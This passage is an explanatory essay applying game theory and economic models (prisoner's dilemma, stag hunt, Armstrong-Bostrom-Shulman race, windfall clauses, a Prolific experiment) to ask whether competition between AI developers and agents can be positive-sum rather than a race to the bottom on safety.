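# Can competition between AI developers and between AI agents be designed to be positive-sum?

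## What a race to the bottom is, and what positive-sum competition is

Competition is a contest between parties who want something they cannot all have, such as a customer, a contract or a technical lead. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers compete with each other, and so do AI agents. Developers are the companies and states that build advanced AI models. Agents are AI systems that act over many steps for the people and firms that use them, for example by buying, selling or negotiating.

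A race to the bottom is competition in which each rival gains by lowering a standard, such as safety, so they all lower it and end up worse off than if they had all kept it. In a race to the top, each rival gains by raising the standard. Competition is positive-sum when its total gains exceed its total losses, including those of people outside the competition.

### Whose gains count, and against what

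Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It classifies outcomes by the sum of everyone's gains and losses. In a zero-sum game such as poker, the total is always zero because the winners gain exactly what the others lose. Trade is usually positive-sum because each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. A lawsuit over a fixed sum of money is negative-sum because one side gains what the other loses and both pay lawyers.

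Whether a contest is positive-sum depends on the baseline. Suppose two developers rush out products with little safety testing and each earns 2, when each would have earned 3 if both had worked carefully. Together they are 4 better off than if they had released nothing, but 2 worse off than if both had been careful. Positive-sum competition, as defined above, is measured against having no contest, while a race to the bottom is measured against everyone keeping the standard, so a single contest can be both. It is therefore consistent to think that AI competition has been good for the world and that it has made AI less safe than it could have been.

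Whether an arrangement is positive-sum also depends on whose gains and losses we count. Suppose an item costs $10 to make, and two sellers have bid the price down to $10, at which 100 people buy it. The sellers then agree to charge $12, and 20 buyers drop out. The sellers gain $2 on each of the 80 remaining sales, or $160, and those 80 buyers lose the same amount. The other 20 lose whatever the item was worth to them above $10, and nobody gains that value. The agreement is therefore positive-sum if we count only the sellers, but negative-sum if we include the buyers. Economists call this collusion, which means that rivals coordinate, by agreement or by learned behaviour, to gain at the expense of customers or outsiders.

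Unlike a race to the bottom, a price war mostly benefits consumers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that a price war is nonetheless a failure of cooperation between companies. Antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. So whether cooperation between rivals is good depends on its externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on someone other than the party who causes them.

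### Markets, winner-take-all contests and arms races

Competitions can have different kinds of prizes. In an ordinary market, many sellers can earn a living at once, so the second-best bakery in town can still sell bread. Each sale also gives a buyer something they wanted.

A winner-take-all contest has one prize. An essay at Econlib likens competition for promotion inside a firm to lobbying for government favours, because only one person gets the post and the runner-up might have created more value by putting the same effort into a specialised role. In many other contests, the winner gets the largest reward and the rest get smaller ones. Askell and colleagues describe technological races this way, as "winner takes more".

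In an arms race only relative position counts, so each side's spending cancels the other's. Stucke (2013), in *Is competition always good?*, gives a homely case. His university planned a $45 million football practice centre to attract recruits, and several rival universities, having seen the plans, began planning more expensive ones. No university gained a lasting advantage, and other student needs went unmet. (Stucke gives no figures for what football earns, so this is an illustration and not a measured loss.)

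The same logic applies between states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a problem he calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country might.

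A single contest can mix all of these. A developer that sells subscriptions competes in a market, but it may also be trying to reach some capability first, and its government may care only about staying ahead of another government. The likely outcome depends heavily on which of these dominates.

### Two payoff tables and a fine

The tables show the payoffs for two developers, A and B, who can each take care or cut corners. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested on two colleagues in 1950.

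| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 from taking care and 4 from cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 from taking care and 2 from cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners either way, and so does B, so each gets 2 although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both took care. This outcome is the table's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that the dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, in which cutting corners alone beats mutual care, which beats mutual corner-cutting, which beats being the only careful one.

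Swap the top two places in that order and the game changes.

| Stag hunt | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cuts corners** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In this game, mutual care is every developer's first choice. Mutual care and mutual corner-cutting are both equilibria, because a developer that abandons care alone drops from 4 to 3, and one that turns careful alone drops from 2 to 1. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. If A assigns probability $p$ to B taking care, then care is worth $4p + 1(1-p)$ to A and cutting corners is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, so care has the higher expected payoff when $p$ is above one half. Jervis stresses that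 such trust is easily lost, because a player who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt that player in turn.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives $1 + 2p$ for care and $2 + 2p$ for cutting corners. Cutting corners is ahead by exactly 1 at every value of $p$, so more trust alone doesn't make care the better choice. It therefore matters a great deal which table describes rival AI developers, and people who call the AI race a stag hunt disagree with the formal models of AI races on this.

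Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperation can sustain itself once enough players cooperate. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, takes the payoffs of the first table and supposes that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. He compares two strategies: always defect (here, always cut corners), and tit for tat, which starts with care and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players expect 7.5 each in total, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the types meet, the defector expects 7 and the tit-for-tat player 4. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt, but from a population split evenly between the two strategies, Skyrms's model still ends in universal defection. By the same arithmetic, tit for tat does better than defection only if more than two thirds of the population play it, and if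 the chance of another round falls below one half, always defecting pays more against either strategy.

A regulator can act more directly by fining any developer that cuts corners. Suppose the fine is 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lone corner-cutter's 4 becomes 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get from care. If both cut corners, each now gets 0.5, and either could get 1 by switching to care. Care is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does, so both developers end up with 3 and nobody pays the fine. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that participants who pursue their own interest produce the outcome the designer wants.

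Any fine above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every case of corner-cutting. A fine of 1.5 works only if the regulator catches more than two thirds of cases. If it catches half, the expected fine is 0.75, and cutting corners is again the better choice. The fine also has to apply to both developers. If it binds only A, A takes care while B cuts corners, and A ends up with 1, worse than the 2 it had before the rule. A common rule is a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once, as opposed to one competitor's own restraint. Jervis similarly argues that each state would give up the power to defect if the others did too, but has reason to keep it if they don't.

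Both tables leave out everyone except the developers. Suppose each developer that cuts corners also does 3 worth of harm to bystanders. If both cut corners, they gain a total of 4 but do 6 worth of harm to the public. The net result is -2, so the competition is negative-sum even compared with having no products at all.

### Why markets usually serve customers, and when they don't

Most economists presume that competition is good for buyers. Stucke, a former US Department of Justice antitrust lawyer and a critic of this presumption, lists what competition can deliver: lower prices, better quality, more choice, innovation, efficiency and growth. It can do this because customers can leave. Friedrich Hayek described competition as a discovery procedure, a way of finding out which products and methods are best when nobody knows in advance.

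The argument covers safety as well as price. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers who know how safe a product is will refuse an unsafe one or pay less for it. A company that sells dangerous goods also loses its reputation and risks lawsuits and regulation. If companies and consumers had perfect information and the market worked well, companies would invest as much in safety as society wants.

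Stucke explains the limits of this using the work of Irving Fisher, an economist who argued over a century ago that competition helps society only if individuals are the best judges of their own interests and those interests align with the group's. Credit cards can fail the first condition, Stucke argues, because lenders compete to exploit overconfident borrowers. Credit rating agencies failed the second before the 2008 financial crisis. Under pressure from the expansion of Fitch, a smaller agency, the two established agencies loosened their requirements to win business. Moody's alone gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The issuers of those securities, not the investors who relied on the grade, chose and paid the agency.

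In response to a later book by Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, an article at Competition Policy International argues that critics often blame competition for what happens in markets dominated by one or a few firms, which by definition are not competitive. This is a fair point about the definition, and a market with three rating agencies does have few firms. But by Stucke's account, standards fell as the third agency grew, which is hard to attribute to a lack of rivals.

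It is fairly clear where AI companies' incentives to invest in safety could be weak. Askell and colleagues expect customers to find complex machine learning models as hard to judge as passengers find aviation software. Harm may also fall on people who didn't buy the product. When Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 for a possible brake fault, pedestrians were at risk as well as the owners. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little reason to weigh the harm a catastrophe would do beyond that amount. And if the first company to release a product takes most of the reward, one that spends time on testing risks losing that reward to a competitor. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't normally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together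 made safety failures costly to the companies that cause them.

Four conditions come out of this, and they serve below as a test for each arena:

1. Quality can be seen by those who choose the winner.
2. Competitors bear the harm they cause.
3. The prize does not go only to the first.
4. The rules bind everyone and are enforced.

The four conditions are a way to organize cases, and nobody has proved them as a theorem. A contest can fail one and still do some good. Patent races, for example, reward the first inventor and still have positive effects on innovation, though they also duplicate work. Meeting all four doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a borrower may understand every term of a credit card and still overestimate his own willpower.

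### Developers and agents

Frontier AI developers are few and can watch one another, but there may be very many AI agents, and voluntary restraint is usually harder in a large group. In the standard model of a public good, each contributor's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, while the burden of contributing stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks dispute whether real cases follow that pattern.

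Developers compete again with every new model, which gives them some reason to protect their reputations. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make this competition more like a single round. Agents can trade thousands of times a day, but repeated trading gives them a reason to behave well only if they can recognise each other, because an agent that can return under a new name has no reputation to lose.

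The two kinds of competition also differ in speed. Developers make their large decisions over weeks or months, which gives a board or regulator time to step in. Trading software can do damage before anyone notices, as it has in flash crashes, when automated trading caused prices to collapse suddenly.

Developers and agents also differ in who writes their rules. Governments write them for developers, but no government has authority over all developers. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict national law may only lead countries to compete to be lenient. Agents often meet on a platform whose owner can decide who enters, what they must disclose and how the software ranks their offers, and can change any of these rules without an international agreement. But the owner also makes money from the market, and the rules that earn it the most may not serve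 the people whose agents trade there.

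## Why competition between AI developers may lower safety

The argument that AI developers will race to the bottom on safety has four premises: being first is worth much more than being second, safety work slows development, a disaster would hurt everyone, no matter who caused it, and no developer can rely on its rivals to be careful. If all four hold, a developer that takes extra care lowers its chance of being first, and a less careful rival can still cause a disaster. Its leaders may therefore cut corners on safety even if they hate doing so.

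Most versions of the argument are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each premise has a serious objection, and most of these objections are stronger for ordinary AI products than for AGI.

### Being first is worth much more than being second

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the leading AI companies as rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will more or less decide the fate of humanity. A developer that believes this has a reason to hurry whether or not the belief is true. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar claim about countries in 2024, writing that one only months behind on AGI might stay behind for good (quoted in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

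But a company can also benefit from letting a rival release first and learning from what goes wrong, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition*. If every company reasons this way, products arrive too late. Choi et al. still find a race to the bottom when the first-mover advantage is large enough to cause premature release, and it is more likely the more similar the rivals' technologies are. The size of the first-mover advantage therefore matters a great deal, and most formal models of AI races simply assume that it is large.

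### Safety work costs speed

Time and computing power spent on safety can't also go into making a model more capable. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that this tax may be close to zero, or even negative, where only safe products perform well in the market. For example, few people would buy a fast self-driving car that crashes.

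*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should make companies invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, since spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality. Catastrophic risk is the exception, because a buyer can tell when a chatbot gives bad answers, but not that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to cause a disaster. As evidence that companies neglect such risks, the paper cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are suggestive, but they don't measure how much testing companies do.

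Customers may also abandon a product once they learn it is unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models this with two developers that race towards a final prize and share a market worth 4 in every round. Working safely costs a developer 1 per round. A developer that skips safety work moves faster and takes a larger share of the market, but customers may find out, in which case it sells nothing that round.

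If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it earns 2.4 in a round when nobody finds out that it is unsafe. A careful developer in its place would earn 1. If customers find out more than about 58% of the time, a developer earns more in each round by being careful, whatever its rival does, so customers alone would keep developers safe.

The final prize can outweigh the loss of customers. In the short race that Cimpeanu and colleagues study, the prize is 10,000 and a careful developer needs 100 rounds to reach it. An unsafe developer that beats a careful one gets the equivalent of 150 a round from the prize, while two careful developers who tie get 50 each. The market, worth 4 a round, hardly matters by comparison. Even if customers always found out, skipping safety against a careful rival would earn more unless it carried more than about a 66% chance of a disaster that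 wiped out the developer's gains. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is negligible per round and customers matter again. The objection about customers therefore depends on the objection to the premise about being first.

Cimpeanu and colleagues add that in the long race, where the risk of disaster is low, developers may be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and that a regulator should then encourage faster innovation. But they count only the developers' payoffs and leave out the bystanders a disaster would harm.

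### A disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it

This premise seems at first to favour caution. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recalls that people in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk. He reportedly set the acceptable probability at about three in a million, and the project went on after the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could bound the risk so precisely.

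In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrain its own technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the least careful player's choice affects the risk, so a player that is more careful than a rival loses strength without reducing the risk. It therefore loosens its limits to match the least careful player's. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restraint, and the player who cares most about winning determines which levels are possible. Minimal restraint by everyone is always an equilibrium, even if everyone fears the catastrophe far more than they want to win.

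*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that each company can make now or later. Under some combinations of risk and competitive pressure, which the paper calls the "suicide region", companies invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The shared risk doesn't hold them back, because a company that stays out still suffers any catastrophe its rival causes. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, the prospect of shared destruction is supposed to restrain both sides.

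Many AI harms aren't shared in this way, though. A company whose product defames someone or leaks medical records can expect to pay for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the worst case is human extinction, after which nobody could sue. A developer can't know whether a failure of its system would be survivable. If the fear of paying for survivable failures keeps the system off the market, it also prevents unsurvivable ones. This result depends on the paper's assumption that both kinds of failure have the same cause.

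### No developer can rely on its rivals' restraint

Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", since a state that understands the danger of AGI will also understand how much it could gain from having it first. Companies face a similar problem. Rivals can't easily check whether a developer is keeping its promise to test carefully, and a developer that keeps its promise while others break theirs falls behind.

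How far this premise holds depends on how a developer's restraint affects its rivals' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has no effect. But Polborn's model often has safer equilibria alongside the reckless one, and if the players move in turn, each seeing what the last one did, only the best equilibrium remains. The models that follow also differ on this point. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two firms that sometimes both choose to pause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from the contest itself, which helps determine what common rules could achieve.

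Some developers may also have more influence than others. When Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated networks in which a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe conduct became much rarer. But their simulations included at least 100 developers, far more than there are at the frontier of AI.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. Each team in the model has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

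A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets $1 - e$. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ enmity. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model includes all four premises. Enmity measures how much worse it is to come second, the minus sign in the score represents how safety slows a team down, a disaster gives everyone 0, and each team chooses its own safety level.

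Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by $\Delta$. Suppose the leader chooses safety level $s$. If the second team stays behind, it gets $(1 - e)s$. To overtake, it has to set its own safety more than $\Delta$ below the leader's, and if it only just does so, it gets about $s - \Delta$. Overtaking pays when

$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

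So the leader keeps its place only if its safety is no higher than $\Delta/e$. Going lower would add risk and gain it nothing. Going higher would let the second team win, at an even lower safety level than the leader's, which is worse for the leader too. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\ 1\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the second team. If both teams had kept to full safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because both teams end up worse off. If enmity falls to 0.2 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 1 and the risk of disaster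 disappears.

The formula also explains why more teams raise the risk of disaster when capabilities are known. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, so the more teams there are, the closer the second-best is likely to be to the best. With the maximum and enmity both at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A higher maximum lowers the risk because skill matters more relative to cutting corners. If the maximum is close to 0, cutting corners is almost the only way to get ahead, and teams take no precautions.

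Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about who is ahead makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster in the same examples is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. This finding does not apply to information that lets customers see how safe a product is. It is also disputed. According to Jensen and colleagues, revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk in a later model by Emery-Xu and others, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

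The model explains why a narrow lead and a strong dislike of losing are dangerous together, but its percentages are not forecasts. It has one race and one winner, with no customers, regulators or second chances. Its units are also arbitrary, since nobody knows how to measure a developer's lead and its safety precautions on the same scale.

### Sharing the winner's gains

If enmity lowers safety, one remedy is to make losing less painful. O'Keefe and others (2020) proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the Armstrong model.

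Let $\tau$ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let $d$ measure how little the companies value the good causes that receive it. When $d$ is 0, a company values the donation as much as its own profit, and when $d$ is 1, the donation is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova and colleagues show that the companies then behave exactly as if enmity had fallen from $e$ to

$$e' = e \cdot \frac{1 - \tau}{1 - \tau d}.$$

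In the earlier example, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If $d$ is also 0.5, a pledge of half the prize lowers effective enmity to about 0.33, which raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. A pledge of three quarters lowers effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader chooses full safety. Under this larger pledge, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.625 even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer faces a 60% chance of losing everything. The second team's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so both teams would want to sign.

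The clause works only because the loser gets something it values when the winner gives money away. If $d$ is 1, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the clause has no effect, however large the pledge. Throwing the winnings away lowers the value of winning and losing by the same proportion, so the incentive to race doesn't change.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Bova and colleagues assume the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so none has to fear being the only one to give up profit, but a single refusal can block it. The winner must also honour its pledge, and they acknowledge that a company with a large enough windfall might be able to obstruct the courts. Finally, the prize must be divisible, and a decisive military advantage, the prize people like Aschenbrenner have in mind, is much harder to share than profits. So the clause seems better suited to companies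 than to states.

### More firms, more money

In the Armstrong model, teams cut safety directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom".

If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to doom, contrary to the usual presumption that more competitors are better for everyone. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, two rivals are usually the worst case, and additional ones make the equilibrium less reckless. Players in that model gain strength by loosening their limits, and a little extra strength is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. By that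 paper's formula, two rivals are worse than three only if winning is worth less to the most reckless player than avoiding a catastrophe. Polborn worked on both models, so the disagreement comes from their different assumptions. Merging AI companies would be hard to justify from either model alone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected payoff for them. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive. An article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, gives Dziuda's explanation: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

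An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, doom is worth $-20$ to every firm, and the chance of doom if AGI is built is 40%. Even a firm certain to win would expect $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rivals are going ahead, it expects $-8$ from staying out and $-6.8$ from joining with a one-in-five chance of winning, as long as its own entry doesn't add much to the risk. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds them all. It doesn't show that they are sincere, since a company could also ask for rules that it expects to hurt its rivals more.

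Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. Below that size, extra resources can lower the chance of doom because firms put some of them into safety. Above it, they make doom more likely. Restricting access to computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would give a few firms a great deal of power, a drawback left out of the model, which covers only speed and safety.

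Jensen and colleagues studied the price of computing power more directly. In their model, developers buy it and divide it between performance and safety, and safety may become harder to achieve as performance improves. For identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance improves. Otherwise it makes a disaster more likely, because developers cut safety as well as performance. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, because that developer gets far enough ahead to be careful. A small subsidy can increase the risk by making rivals more evenly matched. This agrees with the Armstrong formula, in which developers take more risks when their lead is shorter. The result is awkward for regulators, who would have to give one company a large subsidy.

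The more hopeful part of the Bueno de Mesquita model is that if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same commitment would only have made that firm lose. The commitment has to be convincing, however, because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm can quietly drop it when one of them gets close. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a cautious publicly funded AI project could have a similar effect by making private developers more careful.

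### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that decision-makers respond to incentives in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a small online race. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

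Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

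Winners, including those who tied, then risked losing everything they had earned. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. Someone in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and appetite for risk did not reliably predict their choices.

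The payoffs may partly explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, playing Safe throughout leads to a tie and earns 59 units. Playing Unsafe once wins the race and carries only a 10% risk, even in the 90% group, for an expected 99 units. Because being half a step ahead earns such a large prize, the maximum risk matters mainly to people who play Unsafe most of the time.

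Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the first results. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups. But Unsafe play there wasn't a race to the bottom, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each over nine rounds, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

The findings about rivals and about falling behind, including the one in the paper's title, are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original hypotheses had failed, so they are better treated as hypotheses for the next experiment than as confirmed results. The clearest finding is that people copied their rivals. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that someone chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. But in an analysis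 that allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance ($p = 0.057$).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis ($p = 0.048$ and $0.113$). Among people who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

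The experiment also differs from the situation that worries people about AI. Only the winner's own earnings were at risk, so nobody could cause a disaster that hurt a rival or a bystander, and the players were members of the public competing for a few pounds. Every participant had a rival, and no comparison group developed the same technology alone, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less safe or whether people chose Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round.

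## When rival developers would slow down by choice

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer cuts corners whatever its rivals do. Some people argue that the AI race is different, because winning is worth little if the winner's AI is likely to cause a disaster that harms the winner too. If a disaster is likely enough, each developer would rather pause than race, provided the others also pause. The race is then a stag hunt, and developers mainly lack assurance that the others will pause.

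### How a shared disaster changes the game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or race towards AGI. If both pause, both get 0. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $p$, in which case each developer loses 9. Otherwise the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. These invented numbers illustrate how the risk changes the order of the payoffs.

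| A developer's expected payoff | Risk of disaster 5% | Risk of disaster 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.5 | -1 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | -0.45 | -1.8 |
| It pauses, the rival races | -1.4 | -2.6 |

At a 5% risk, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it is a stag hunt, in which a developer does better by pausing if its rival also pauses. If the rival races, the developer still does better by racing, because the rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

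Racing against a rival that has paused is worth $(1-p) - 9p$, which is negative when the risk of disaster, $p$, is above 10%. More generally, if a disaster is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is $1/(1+k)$, which is 50% when $k$ is 1 and 1% when $k$ is 99. How much a developer hates losing doesn't affect the threshold, because it can't lose to a rival that has paused.

The fear of losing does affect how much trust a developer needs. At a 20% risk, pausing is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. At a 12% risk, that threshold rises to 81%, but it would be 69% if losing carried no penalty. So even when the race is a stag hunt, developers may need a lot of trust in each other to pause.

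In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) make a different case for the stag hunt, applied to the United States and China. They point out that one country can use an AI model without preventing another from using it, since anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes. In their version, the stag, or reward for cooperating, is partly trade and partly avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. But only one country can be ahead, so a government that values the lead for its own sake may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

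### When the developers disagree about the risk

The stag-hunt argument holds only if every developer believes the risk is above the threshold. Suppose developer A thinks the risk is 20% and developer B thinks it is 5%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects -2.6 from pausing and -1.8 from racing, so it races too, even though it considers the race disastrous.

Askell and colleagues describe the same problem. A company that underestimates the danger sees little harm in breaking an agreement to be careful. More cautious companies can predict this and expect to fall behind without gaining anything from their caution. Even a suspicion that a rival is less worried may be enough to prevent a pause, because it lowers the trust that pausing depends on.

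Evidence about the risk could therefore help developers cooperate, but only if it persuades the least worried of them. It could also do harm, because if tests convinced everyone that the risk was 5%, two developers that had been pausing would start to race.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Real developers watch one another and change speed, rather than choosing once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this with two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a pause stops its progress without undoing it.

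A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, also rises over time at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, either stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

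Before any disaster, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development has no direct cost in the model, so a firm holds back only if it fears a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, they go at full speed until they reach the threshold, then advance only as fast as the threshold moves. If one firm is ahead, it may pause until the other catches up.

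The main result is easiest to follow if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, $\lambda$. Two tied firms that pace along the threshold see their profits grow at rate $g(\alpha - \beta)$ with no risk. If they race, profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$, but with a hazard of $\lambda$. Both firms therefore prefer racing together to pacing together when

$$\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

Below this cutoff, pacing can't last. A firm could race and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, even if its rival paced forever. When the firms also care little enough about the distant future, the only equilibrium outcome from a tie at the threshold is that both race forever, even if they can reward and punish each other for past conduct.

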